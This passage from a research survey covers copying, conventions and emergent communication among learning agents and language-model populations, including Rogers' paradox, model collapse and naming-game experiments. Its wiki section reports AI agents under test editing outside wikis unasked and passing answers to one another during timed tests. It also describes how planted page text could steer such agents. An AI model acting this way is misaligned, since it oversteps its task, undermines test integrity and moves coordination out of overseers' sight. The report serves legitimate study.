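All the copiers beat the best solo learner while the expert was present. After the expert left, model-free learners that had used decision biasing did worse than those that had never had an expert, because they had stayed so close to the expert's path that they knew little about the rest of the grid. Model-based learners that used decision biasing kept improving and eventually did best, because they could plan new routes with their maps. Value shaping worked well with both kinds of learner.

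Model-based copiers also ended up with more accurate matches to the expert's map than solo learners did, especially near the rewards, although the expert never shared its map. Copying led them to those areas, where they learned the layout from their own experience. They recovered when the researchers swapped two rewards or moved the starting points. The walls stayed in place, so the experiment doesn't show whether a map learned this way helps when the layout changes.

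### Rogers' paradox

All these novices had a reliable expert to learn from. In a population where anyone may copy anyone, an agent can easily copy another copier, whose information may be long out of date. Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, worked out the consequences for an imaginary species, the snerdwump.

In each generation, a share p of the population copies and the rest learn individually. The environment changes between generations with probability u. Behaviour that suits the current environment is worth 1, and outdated behaviour is worth 0 on average. An individual learner finds the suitable behaviour but loses c in doing so. A copier loses nothing and adopts the behaviour of a random member of the previous generation.

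Let q be the probability that a copier's behaviour is up to date. With probability 1 − p it copied an individual learner, whose behaviour was right at the time. With probability p it copied another copier, whose behaviour was right with probability q. In either case the environment must not have changed since, so

q = (1 − u)[(1 − p) + pq], which gives q = (1 − u)(1 − p) / [1 − p(1 − u)].

With a learning cost of 0.2 and a change rate of 0.1, the payoffs are:

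| Share copying | Copier | Individual learner | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost 0% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 25% | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| 56% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 75% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Almost 100% | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.00 |

The first copiers do well because nearly everyone they could copy has just checked the environment. Copying spreads as long as copiers earn more than individual learners. It stops when 0.9(1 − p)/(1 − 0.9p) = 0.8, which gives a share of copiers of p = 5/9, or about 56%. Everyone then earns 0.8, the same as if nobody copied. This result is known as Rogers' paradox, because copying spreads by benefiting the copier but leaves the population no better off.

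A more stable environment doesn't raise the average payoff. If the change rate falls to 0.05, about 79% of the population copies, and the average is still 0.8.

The population would do best, at about 0.82, if only a third copied. Each additional copier makes others less likely to find up-to-date information, but bears little of that loss itself. Up-to-date information is therefore a public good that individual learners bear the burden of producing. According to *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making*, economic models similarly predict that people who can observe others' discoveries will explore less than would be best for the group. Experiments with people have given mixed results.

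### Copying more selectively

The paradox holds only if the sole benefit of copying is that it spares agents the effort of learning for themselves. *Nash Equilibrium of Social-Learning Agents in a Restless Multiarmed Bandit Game* recounts that Boyd and Richerson pointed this out and showed that copying can benefit a population if it also makes individual learning easier or more accurate.

Another solution is critical copying, which Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda proposed in 2007. A critical copier tests what it copies and learns for itself if the copy fails. If everyone did this in the example, at most one copy in ten would fail, so the average payoff would be at least 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.98, minus the cost of testing. This is better than 0.8 if testing costs less than 0.18. But an agent that skipped the test would earn 0.9, so everyone has a reason to test only if testing costs less than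 0.08.

A payoff-biased copier copies whoever is doing best. In the example, a copier that could always pick out an up-to-date agent would earn 0.9 however many others copied, since only a change in the latest generation could make what it copied out of date. This works only while somebody still learns individually, because if everybody copies, no agent will be up to date after the first change.

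People often copy in this way. *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* found that half of all entries in a set of contests were very similar to the current leader's. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a machine's discovery could also spread through copying. Participants solved puzzles in which the best strategy was to accept early losses for larger gains later. Only one of 600 people in the all-human populations discovered this strategy.

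In 15 other populations, three of the eight members of the first generation were trained Q-learners, which had found the strategy within five minutes. Members of each later generation saw the scores of five players from the previous one and chose whom to watch. Across the experiment, 86.7% chose the highest scorer. In nine of the 15 populations, people still used the strategy four generations after the machines were gone. It died out in the other six, so copying the best performer helped preserve the discovery but didn't guarantee that it would last.

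### The 2010 tournament

Rogers compared only two ways of learning. To compare many more, Rendell, Boyd and colleagues (2010), in *Why Copy Others?*, held a computer tournament modelled on Axelrod's, with a first prize of €10,000. They received 104 strategies. The agents lived in a world with 100 possible behaviours, most of them with low payoffs and a few with high ones, and any payoff could change from one round to the next. In each round, an agent chose one of three moves:

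1. **Innovate** gave it the exact payoff of a random behaviour it didn't know.
2. **Observe** showed it a behaviour that another agent was using, with some risk of error about the behaviour or its payoff.
3. **Exploit** used a behaviour it already knew, and was the only move that earned anything.

Agents had a 1 in 50 chance of dying each round, and those with higher average payoffs were more likely to leave offspring with the same strategy. A strategy's score was its average share of the population over the last 2,500 of 10,000 rounds. Strategies first competed in pairs, and then the ten best competed together under varying conditions.

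The winner, discountmachine, learned almost entirely by observing, and gave less weight to older information. Observing took as long as innovating and was less accurate, but other agents usually exploited the best behaviour they knew, so a copier saw behaviours they had already selected. An innovator got a random behaviour, which was probably poor.

Successful strategies also spent little time learning, and did most of it just after payoffs had dropped, when the environment had probably changed. *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* reports a later tournament in a similar world, where agents collectively improved behaviours and this favoured blind copying and conformity.

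The tournament rewarded strategies for spreading. Copying also spreads in Rogers' model, but the population gains nothing from it, so the tournament result doesn't refute Rogers. The agents also didn't have to discover a good copying rule, because people had written their strategies. Agents may be able to learn such a rule, however. Researchers have documented at least 26 social learning strategies in people, and *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* argues that ordinary learning from rewards can explain important parts of them.

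### Copying across generations of language models

Language models can copy one another when developers train a new model on text that an older one produced. Rare words and facts tend to disappear first, in a process known as model collapse. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, November 2026) used Rogers' ideas to separate two causes: lossy copies, which leave out something that is still true, and outdated copies, which accurately repeat something that is no longer true.

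Le considers a lineage of models, each trained on a mixture of fresh human text and text from its predecessor. Let qₜ be the share of facts that generation t gets right. Then

qₜ₊₁ = φ + (1 − φ) σ (1 − u) qₜ,

where φ is the probability that the fresh text supplies a fact, σ the probability that copying preserves it, and u the probability that it changes between generations. The share of facts for which the model gives an outdated answer, zₜ, follows

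zₜ₊₁ = (1 − φ) σ (u qₜ + zₜ).

Suppose fresh text supplies 30% of the facts in each generation and the rest are copied from the previous one. If the facts stay the same but copying preserves only 90% of them, the lineage settles at 0.3/(1 − 0.7 × 0.9), or 81% correct, and the other 19% are missing. If copying is perfect but 10% of facts change each generation, it also settles at 81%, but the other 19% of answers are outdated, which is harder for a user to notice than missing answers.

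Le first tested lossy copying with simple models that predict each word from the two before it. Each generation trained on 30,000 words and punctuation marks from the previous model's output and from one book, either Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* or *Moby-Dick*. After 12 generations without fresh text, the Darwin lineage's training text contained 20% of the rare words it had started with. With 10% fresh text it kept 49%, and with 30% it kept 75%. Le predicted these figures by treating each generation as a random sample of the last one's words, so a rare word disappears if it isn't drawn. The predictions were made without fitting anything to the results, and they were off by at most 0.03.

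The same calculation underestimated how many rare words OPT-125m, a small pretrained language model, would retain. After ten generations, the lineage kept 59% of its rare words, against a predicted 33%. Each generation trained only on its predecessor's output, but the loss was smaller than predicted because each one started again from the original pretrained weights, which copying couldn't change.

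To study outdated copies, Le invented 2,000 people, each living in one of 50 cities, and had some of them move between generations. The table shows OPT-125m's answers about where they lived, with 30% fresh text:

| Chance of moving | Restarting from pretrained weights: correct / outdated | Inheriting the last model's weights: correct / outdated | Fresh text only: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% / 0% | 65% / 0% | 55% |
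| 0.1 | 18% / 3% | 50% / 8% | 53% |
| 0.4 | 12% / 8% | 28% / 21% | 53% |

Inheriting weights helped models accumulate facts, but it also preserved facts that had stopped being true. For the restarted lineages, Le measured φ and σ in the unchanging world and used them to predict correct and outdated answers in the changing worlds. The average errors for correct and outdated answers were 0.023 and 0.015 for people mentioned a few times in the text, and 0.009 and 0.025 for those mentioned least. The equations failed for the most mentioned people, with errors of up to 0.7, and described lineages with inherited weights poorly. They therefore describe knowledge that passes through text well, but not knowledge stored in a network that keeps training.

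Developers usually filter model-written text before training on it, and Le treats these filters as ways of choosing what to copy. Keeping the text to which a model assigns the highest probability amounts to conformist copying, since it favours what is already common. When OPT-125m trained on the more likely half of its predecessor's output, it kept 5% of its rare words, compared with 57% when it trained on a random half. Checking each statement against the world before copying it would be critical copying, but Le hasn't yet tried that in a lineage of models.

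### Who keeps paying to learn?

Someone has to write the fresh text. In the last part of the paper, Le supposes that people can either find out a fact themselves at a cost c or ask the current model for free. What they write becomes training data for the next model. Le studied this with equations and simulations, not with real users.

People switch to asking as long as the model's accuracy is above 1 − c, and back to finding out when it is below. The model's accuracy therefore settles at 1 − c, and so does the average payoff. With perfect copying, the share of training text that comes from people who found out for themselves must be

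f = u(1 − c) / [c(1 − u)].

In Rogers' example, where c = 0.2 and u = 0.1, this share is 44%, the same as the share of snerdwumps that learned individually. If models also write 30% of the training text directly, 63% of people have to find things out to supply it. Once models write more than 56% of the text, people no longer gain by asking them.

Even if the world never changes, some agents have to keep learning for themselves just to replace the facts that copying loses. If copying preserves 90% of facts and c is still 0.2, the required share of such learners is 29%.

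The paradox is less severe when the cost of learning differs between people, because those with the highest costs gain from asking a language model. With costs spread evenly between 0 and 0.6, the average payoff in Le's model was 0.84, compared with 0.70 without a language model. Making answers easy to check helps more. If finding out costs 0.3 and checking an answer costs 0.05, the average payoff rises from 0.70 to 0.93, and the population stays there. When too few people check, the language model becomes less accurate and checking becomes more worthwhile, so more people do it.

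## Conventions: shared practices that nobody chose

Copying others helps when they have discovered something useful. It can also help when the copied behavior has no merit of its own, as long as everyone else does it too. Driving on the right is no safer than driving on the left, but driving on the same side as everyone else is much safer.

A convention is a regular way of acting that agents follow because the others do, where another way would have served as well. The standard analysis comes from the philosopher David Lewis in 1969, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets it out. In a situation that keeps recurring, a regularity R is a convention if

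1. everyone follows R;
2. everyone expects everyone else to follow R;
3. everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
4. everyone prefers that everyone follow R, provided that at least all but one do;
5. everyone would prefer that everyone follow some incompatible alternative, R′, if at least all but one followed that.

All this must also be common knowledge: everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

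The fourth condition requires more than a Nash equilibrium. In the stag hunt, two hunters who both hunt hare are in equilibrium, but neither prefers that the other hunt hare, so hunting hare is not a convention.

Programs can hardly meet the requirement of common knowledge, and people may not need to meet it. Tyler Burge argued that an isolated society's language would still be conventional even if everyone there believed it was the only possible one. Experiments with agents therefore use the looser definition given above, under which the private codes of Hanabi teams are also conventions.

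Three other patterns can look the same from outside:

| Pattern | Why an agent takes part | If all the others switched |
|---|---|---|
| Convention | Matching the others pays, and another way would do as well | It would switch too |
| Norm | The others punish those who don't | It would switch if they punished the old behaviour |
| Conformity | It follows the majority, whether or not that brings any benefit | It would switch, even to something worse |
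| Mere sameness | It is a copy of the same model and makes the same choice alone | It would carry on as before |

Lewis argued that conventions tend to become norms, because anyone who breaks one goes against what others expect and prefer. Margaret Gilbert replied that a group could keep a convention without ever punishing anyone for breaking it. The distinction between conventions and norms matters for social dilemmas because sanctions can make an agent clean a river when it would rather eat apples, whereas a convention works only if following it is already in each agent's interest.

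### The naming game

The naming game is a simple model of how a convention can arise when agents meet in pairs. According to *Statistical physics of social dynamics* (2007), it goes back to a 1995 paper by Luc Steels. *A gentle introduction to the minimal Naming Game* (Baronchelli, 2017) describes a simplified version in which N agents need a name for one object. Each agent starts with an empty list of words.

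1. Two agents meet at random, one as speaker and one as hearer.
2. The speaker says a random word from its list, or invents one if the list is empty.
3. If the hearer doesn't know the word, it adds the word to its list.
4. If the hearer does know it, both agents delete every other word from their lists.

At first, agents invent about N/2 different words, and most encounters fail. The hearer learns a word from each failure, so the agents' word lists begin to overlap. Encounters then succeed more often, and each success removes competing words.

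The last stage, with only two words left, shows why one of them wins. Let a and b be the shares of agents that know only word A or only word B, and m the share that know both. When an A-only agent meets a B-only agent, either is equally likely to speak, so neither word gains on average. Two agents that know both words are equally likely to settle on either. But an agent that knows one word tends to win over an agent that knows both, and the word with more single-word agents has more chances to do this. Averaged over all encounters, the lead changes at the rate

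d(a − b)/dt = m(a − b),

where one unit of time is N encounters. If 40% know only A, 30% only B and 30% both, A's lead of 10 percentage points grows by about 3 points over the next N encounters. A tie has no such tendency, but chance soon breaks it. Once everyone knows the same single word, no further encounter can change anything.

Baronchelli reports that the number of encounters needed grows roughly as N^1.5, where N is the number of agents. Four times as many agents need about eight times as many encounters, or twice as many per agent.

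### Language models in the naming game

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran a similar game with language models in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, which *Science Advances* published in 2025. In every encounter, two of 24 agents each chose one of ten letters at the same time. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt contained its last five encounters and an instruction to maximise its own points, but no mention of a larger population.

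Every population agreed on a letter. Groups of agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet or either of two versions of Llama 3 did so within about 15 rounds of encounters across the population, and those running the older Llama 2 took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups choosing among 26 names.

Different runs settled on different letters, which is evidence of a convention, since similarity between the agents alone would have produced the same letter each time. But when the pool was the whole alphabet, agents overwhelmingly chose "A" before they had met any others, and the population always settled on it, so that agreement owed much more to the agents' similarity.

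Even with the ten-letter pool, some letters won more often than others. To find out why, Flint Ashery and colleagues gave agents two names, Q and M. Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time in its first encounter and 48.7% in its second, neither significantly different from half. In the third, it chose M 56.3% of the time, and populations went on to favour M.

The asymmetry appeared after failures. Agents that had failed to match with M and then with Q went back to M in 85% of cases, but those that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q in only 45%. Each agent therefore has the bias in how it responds to its history, though not in its first choice, so it is slightly misleading to say that only the group has it.

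In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) gave four models pairs of words with social meanings. They measured how likely each model was to choose each word in every possible state of a five-encounter memory, then used these probabilities to simulate large populations. Interaction could strengthen or reverse a model's initial preference, or create one where there had been none. With "her" and "his", Qwen and Phi populations settled on "her" and GPT-4o and Llama populations on "his", although the four models' first choices were nearly identical.

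Group size had a large effect. GPT-4o was close to neutral between "White" and "African" at the start, but its populations increasingly settled on "African" as they grew:

| Agents | Runs that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 60% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

A few lucky early matches can decide the outcome in a small group, but in a large one luck averages out and even a slight bias determines the result. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words, so a trial with ten agents can fail to show the outcome that a thousand would reliably reach. A few large Llama populations never agreed.

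### Overturning a convention

Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested how hard it is to change a convention. They started with populations in which every agent remembered only successful matches on one name, then added committed agents that always used the other name.

The whole population switched when the number of committed agents exceeded a critical level, but otherwise the others mostly kept the old name. The critical share was as low as 2% for Llama 3, or about one agent in a group of 48, and as high as 67%, a majority, for Llama 2. Even without committed agents, Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the name they were biased against. In an experiment with people, the threshold was about 25%.

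The models' thresholds aren't strictly comparable, because the Llama 3 test used a larger group and a shorter memory. But for a given model, the name that tended to win when the agents started fresh was also harder to replace. Anyone trying to change a convention therefore needs to know the population's bias as well as its size.

### Following the majority

In the naming game, agents gain by matching each other's choices. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia removed that incentive in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), published in *Science Advances* in 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*. Half the agents started with one of two meaningless options and half with the other. At each step, a randomly chosen agent saw a list of the other agents' current options and picked one for itself. The agents had no memory, received no reward and weren't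 prompted to agree with anyone, so any tendency to follow the majority was conformity.

Let m be the difference between the two camps as a share of the group, so that a 60–40 split gives m = 0.2. The probability of choosing the first option was close to

P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1],

where β is the "majority force". If 60% of the group hold an option, an agent chooses it 50% of the time with β = 0, 60% with β = 1 and 83% with β = 4. The curve fitted nine of the ten models. The exception, GPT-3.5 Turbo, sometimes went against a small majority.

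The group's behaviour depends on two thresholds. For small m, the agents' choices produce an average lead of about βm, so a lead shrinks if β is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Complete agreement requires more. When everyone else agrees, an agent still dissents with a probability of about e^(−2β), so N agents produce about N × e^(−2β) dissenters. This number is below one only if

β > ½ ln N,

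which is 1.96 for 50 agents and 3.45 for 1,000. Larger groups therefore need a stronger majority force, but for most models the force weakened as the group grew. Where the two meet, agreement breaks down, in the sense that the time needed to reach it starts to grow exponentially:

| Model | Estimated critical group size |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | about 30 |
| GPT-4o | about 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 |
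| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | more than 1,000, the largest size tested |

More capable models generally had higher limits. These models are now more than two years old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. De Marzo and colleagues compare the limits with Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain stable informal groups of up to about 200. The comparison is loose because, as Öz (2026) points out in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, people coordinate through relationships, language and institutions, while these agents only read lists of choices.

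Larger groups found it harder to agree in De Marzo and colleagues' experiment, whereas in the naming game large populations usually agreed, and more predictably. Flint and colleagues attribute the contrast to what agents can see. An agent in the naming game remembers five encounters however large the population is, while De Marzo and colleagues' agents see a list of everyone's choices, which grows with the group. De Marzo and colleagues also swapped the two options' labels at random to cancel any bias towards one of them, and in the naming game such a bias helps large populations agree.

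Conformity can do harm when one option is better than the others. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, reports that two follow-up preprints found that models adopted wrong answers and unsafe values by conforming.

### The wiki episode of 2026

Between 24 May and 22 June 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing made thousands of edits to a few small German wikis. In timed tests, the agents had to find figures from public statistics websites. Nobody had asked them to cooperate, but they used the wikis to pass questions and answers to other agents with the same task. Four independent researchers published the full record in September.

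In *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) analysed the 1,201 usernames that had written on at least one page about a test task. Usernames don't match agents exactly, because some agents changed names and a few shared one. Half of the usernames were active for two hours or less. Agents remembered nothing after their tests, so one group could pass something on to the next only through the pages.

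A new arrival had to decide where to write, what to call itself and how to phrase its message. In all three cases, the probability of taking an option was close to that option's share of what the agent could see:

- **Pages.** The wiki listed its latest edits. A page that accounted for a fifth of the last 100 was the next choice about a fifth of the time. Recent visibility mattered much more than how many agents had already written there.
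- **Names.** Agents built names such as OpenAIResearchHelperMay08 from a shared stock of pieces. If 20% of recent names contained "Scout", so did about 20% of new ones.
- **Wording.** Agents followed the mix of forms already on the page, for example "R4" or "#4" for the fourth round of a test. When the page and the recent edits elsewhere favoured different forms, they followed the page 72% of the time.

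The researchers then built a simple copying model for each choice:

| Choice | Model | Result in the model | Result in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page | Start a new page with probability 0.26; otherwise pick one of the last 100 edits at random and write on that page | 8.4% of pages attract at least 10 usernames, 0.5% at least 40 | 9.7% and 0.7% |
| Name | Use three pieces, each invented with probability 0.07 and otherwise copied from the last 30 names | 252 different pieces, the commonest used 477 times | 256 and 432 |
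| Wording | Copy the mix of forms on the page, with some allowance for habit | Two uses match more often on the same page than on different pages, by 15 percentage points | 19 points |

The page model is the most convincing of the three. Its one parameter is the observed rate at which agents started pages, so the researchers didn't tune it to the distribution the model predicts, although they did take each agent's number of edits from the record. They chose the name model's value of 0.07 to match the two results in the table, so only its fit to the rest of the distribution tests the model.

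The paper describes each model as having one free parameter, but the wording model has two for each of the 17 pairs of forms. If ρ is form A's share of what the agent sees, the probability of writing A is

P(A) = μ_A + (1 − μ_A − μ_B)ρ.

Here μ_A is the probability that an agent writes A when it sees only B, and μ_B is the probability that it writes B when it sees only A. The researchers interpret these "floors" as the model's own habits. Agents that saw only "#4" wrote "R4" 5% of the time, and agents that saw only "confirmed" wrote "CONFIRMED" 14% of the time.

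Proportional copying is weaker than majority-following. A form with a 60% share gets about 60% of new uses, as it would with a majority force of 1, so its lead doesn't grow on average. Which form prevails then depends on chance and the early writers. Shared terms probably helped agents understand one another's notes, which would make "R4" a convention. The benefit of copying capital letters is less clear.

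There is no log of what the agents read. Agents with the same task often arrived at about the same time and wrote on the same pages, so they might have made some of the same choices without copying each other.

### Identical choices by copies of one model

Anthropic has shown how similar agents' choices can be. In one experiment, 30 agents built on the same model started work on a game at the same time. Each had to name a branch (a separate line of work in the project's code), and 18 chose "mvp-game-loop". In a writers' workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When a group of agents had to make something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer (a program that simulates light to draw images) or a compiler that can compile itself.

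The story titles are the clearest evidence of sameness, because agents in separate runs can't copy each other. The branch names are nearly as clear, because the agents all started at once and matching names were more likely to cause confusion than to help. The ray tracers and compilers are weaker evidence, because those agents could communicate.

A comparison group whose members never interact can show whether agents agree because they formed a convention or because they are alike. Vera (2026), in *Lexical Consensus*, used such a group to study simple programs that learned invented words for pictures. The programs came to share a vocabulary, but the comparison suggested that this was mostly because they all used the same image-recognition network. By contrast, single GPT-4o agents chose almost evenly between the two words, so the agreement in the populations that always settled on "African"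 came from interaction.

### What it takes to steer a population

Committed agents can overturn a convention, but they have no effect on agents that act alike without observing one another. Those agents will behave differently only if their model, instructions or circumstances change. Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more than its test agents did, because their contexts will differ.

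Conformists respond to the majority they see, which may not be the real one. At a majority force of 4, a list that falsely shows 60% support for an option would lead 83% of the agents that read it to choose that option.

Anyone who could write on a page before the wiki agents arrived could influence them. De Marzo and colleagues consider this their most serious finding, because such influence requires no access to the models or their instructions. How long it lasts depends on the agents' habits. Suppose every page starts with only form A, each new group of agents sees only what the previous group wrote, and the two floors are equal. For terms coined on the wiki, the floors added up to 0.09 on average, so A would still have an 81% share after five groups. For habits such as capitalisation, they added up to 0.28, so A's share would fall to 60%.

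New terms, procedures and claims about the right answer are therefore easier to plant than changes to a model's usual style. The wiki's agents kept no memory of earlier tests and knew its past only from the pages, so none of them could remember an earlier practice and object, as older members of a human community might.

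## Emergent communication: signals that acquire meaning through use

The naming game has only one object, so agents just have to agree on its name. More often, a sender knows something that a receiver doesn't, and the two need a different signal for each thing the sender might report. Communication is emergent when signals get their meaning from the agents' learning and not from a designer.

### The Lewis signalling game

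The standard model comes from the same 1969 book in which David Lewis analysed conventions. Its simplest version works as follows:

1. The world is in state 1 or state 2, and only the sender sees which.
2. The sender chooses signal A or signal B.
3. The receiver sees the signal but not the state, and chooses act 1 or act 2.
4. Both agents get 1 if the act matches the state and 0 if it doesn't.

Neither signal means anything at first. A signalling system is a pair of policies with which the agents always succeed. There are two such systems here, one that uses A for state 1 and B for state 2, and one that does the reverse. Both work equally well, so the one the agents settle on is a convention.

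In *Learning to signal*, Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues studied very simple learners that play this game by drawing balls from urns. The sender has one urn for each state, with balls marked A and B. The receiver has one urn for each signal, with balls marked 1 and 2. Every urn starts with one ball of each kind. In each round, the sender draws a ball from the urn for the current state and sends the signal marked on the ball. The receiver then draws a ball from the urn for that signal and takes the action marked on the ball. Both put their balls back, and if they succeeded, each adds another ball of the same kind to the urn it drew from.

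Suppose that in the first round the state is 2, the sender draws A and the receiver draws 2. The chances in the next round are then:

| State | Signal | Chance that the sender chooses it | Chance that the receiver then acts correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 1 | B | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | A | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | B | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The overall chance of success has risen only from 50% to 51.4%. But because of that one success with A in state 2, B now works better than A in state 1, although the sender has never used B. When 80% of the balls in every urn favour the same system, the agents succeed 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, and at 98% they succeed 96% of the time.

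Argiento and colleagues proved that if the two states are equally likely, the success rate approaches 100% with probability 1. The agents settle on each of the two signaling systems half the time.

This guarantee doesn't extend to larger games. *The efficacy of human learning in Lewis Skyrms signaling games* (2021) reports that simple reinforcement learners fail to reach a signalling system in about 9% of simulated runs with three states, 21% with four and 59% with eight. In *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*, Skyrms describes how agents can get stuck in a game with three states. The sender uses one signal for two of the states and either of the other two signals for the third. The receiver has to guess between the two states that share a signal, so the agents succeed two thirds of the time.

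### When one state is much more common

Now suppose state 1 occurs 90% of the time. A receiver that always chooses act 1 succeeds in 90% of rounds. If the sender also picks its signals at random, neither agent can gain by changing its strategy alone. The sender can't affect the reward, because the receiver ignores the signals. A receiver that began to choose act 2 after signal B would succeed in only half of all rounds. Game theorists call this a pooling equilibrium.

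Small changes don't help the agents escape. Let x₁ and x₂ be the probabilities that the sender uses B in states 1 and 2, and let y be the probability that the receiver chooses act 2 after B. The slope of the expected reward U is

∂U/∂y = 0.1x₂ − 0.9x₁.

With random signals, x₁ and x₂ are both 0.5 and the slope is −0.4, so a receiver that follows its gradient goes back to act 1. The slope is positive only if the sender is more than nine times as likely to use B in state 2 as in state 1. But the sender has no reason to become that informative while the receiver ignores its signals. If the states are equally likely, the slope is 0.5(x₂ − x₁), so even a slight chance difference between x₁ and x₂ gives the receiver a reason to respond.

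Skyrms makes this argument for populations where successful strategies spread, and the slope shows that it also applies to two gradient learners. In the population model, a little random experimentation makes pooling unstable unless the common state has a probability above about 0.78. If receivers experiment twice as often as senders, pooling is never stable. If acting correctly in the rare state earned 9 instead of 1, the two states would count equally, which is why a rare predator can still be worth an alarm call.

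Listening can also take effort. In an example from Skyrms's *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* (2008), one state is only twice as likely as the other, but the receiver loses 0.1 in payoff by paying attention and the sender loses 0.3 by using one of the signals. If just one agent departs from the pooling equilibrium, that agent is strictly worse off.

### How neural networks learn to signal

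Researchers usually train neural agents on referential games. *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* (Boldt and Mortensen, 2025) uses a typical one. A sender network sees an object with several attributes and writes a message as a string of symbols. A receiver network reads the message and tries to pick out the object from a set that also contains distractors.

Discrete symbols make the sender hard to train. A network learns through small adjustments, but no symbol lies halfway between A and B, so the receiver's error provides no gradient for adjusting the sender.

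One solution is to learn from reward, as the urn learners do. The sender tries a message and becomes more likely to send it again if the receiver succeeds, but the reward doesn't show which symbol in the message helped.

Agents can also learn to communicate by passing gradients through the channel. In DIAL, which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2016, agents exchange noisy real numbers during training. The receiver's error flows back through these numbers into the sender's network, so the sender learns in which direction to change its message. After training, the agents round their messages to discrete symbols. DIAL relies on central training because each sender's update uses gradients from inside the receiver. Agents with different owners would probably not share these gradients.

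Capone (2026), in *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward*, compared training with gradients to training with reward alone. A speaker network saw a few examples of a rule for transforming coloured grids and wrote a message of eight symbols from an alphabet of 32. An executor network then had to apply the rule to a new grid, with only the message to tell it which rule to use. On three-step rules that were absent from training, the executor trained with gradients got 19.1% of the new grids exactly right, about the same as when the speaker could send unrestricted real numbers. With reward alone, it got 15.8%.

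The reward-trained agents did this well only if they learned single steps first. When they trained on all the rules from the start, they scored 2.3%, because the speaker sent nearly the same message whatever it saw. The executor learned to ignore the message, and the speaker then gained nothing by varying it, which is another case of pooling. A bonus for messages that depended on what the speaker saw raised the score to 15.0%. Gradient training worked in any order.

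Capone couldn't predict which sets of rules would cause this collapse, and one set never caused it. The scores also depended on training the speaker's visual network separately. When that network learned from reward alone, the agents solved only 1.7% of the new grids.

### Codes that work but don't generalise

In a compositional code, the parts of a message correspond to parts of its meaning. Suppose objects come in ten colours and ten shapes. A sender could learn 100 unrelated signals, or learn ten colour symbols and ten shape symbols and combine them. With the second code, it can describe a green star the first time it sees one, provided it has seen other green things and other stars.

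Lazaridou and colleagues established the modern neural version of the referential game in 2017. *From Signals to Structure* (Talebirad, Redman and colleagues, 2026) summarises later work, in which agents developed codes that worked but often weren't compositional. This is unsurprising when the same objects keep coming up and there are enough signals for each to have its own, because unrelated signals then earn as much reward as compositional ones. Such a code doesn't help with new objects, so a high training score is weak evidence that agents have anything like a language.

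Compositional codes appear more reliably when the inputs have a clear structure, when new learners repeatedly take over the code, or when the sender gains by being easy to learn from. Kirby and colleagues argued in 2015 that such codes emerge only when a code must be both simple enough to learn from limited examples and expressive enough to distinguish what its users want to talk about.

In an earlier experiment with people, vocabularies shrank without the second pressure. Each participant learned words for 27 meanings from the previous participant's answers. Capone's reanalysis found that only two to five distinct words were left within ten generations. When the experimenters removed words with more than one meaning from each set of examples, about 16 remained on average.

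Researchers often measure compositionality by topographic similarity, the correlation between how much two objects differ and how much their messages differ. A code can score low and still generalise to some extent. Capone's codes scored low, and the message for a two-step rule almost never contained the usual message for either step. Yet the executor could carry out some new three-step rules.

### Does anyone listen?

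In 2019, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues distinguished positive signalling, in which an agent's messages depend on what it has seen or is about to do, from positive listening, in which messages change what the recipient does. They showed that researchers can easily mistake one of these for full communication.

In the game with a 90% state, signals can carry information without having any effect. If the sender always uses A in state 1 and B in state 2, its signals carry 0.47 bits each, which is all the information there is about the state, but the receiver may still choose act 1 every time.

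Signalling and listening need different tests. Researchers test for signalling by measuring the statistical dependence between messages and what the sender observed or did, or by checking whether they can work out the state from the message. They test for listening by changing the message, keeping everything else the same and seeing whether the receiver acts differently. Lowe and colleagues found agents whose messages matched their own next actions even though their partners ignored the messages. The messages and actions matched simply because the same layers of the sender's network produced both.

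Capone used both kinds of test. On unfamiliar two-step rules, giving the executor a message from a different episode cut the share of grid cells it filled in correctly from 87% to 35% with gradient training, and from 81% to 36% with reward training. A new executor could also learn the code from the speaker's messages, so the code wasn't usable only by the original pair of networks.

An observer can run these tests without understanding the messages, which helps because people may be unable to read the codes. In Capone's reward-trained code, many rules shared a message, and the groupings had little to do with how people describe those rules. In the gradient-trained code, with 239 families of rules, the most common message for a family was used only a quarter of the time, so a dictionary would be of limited use.

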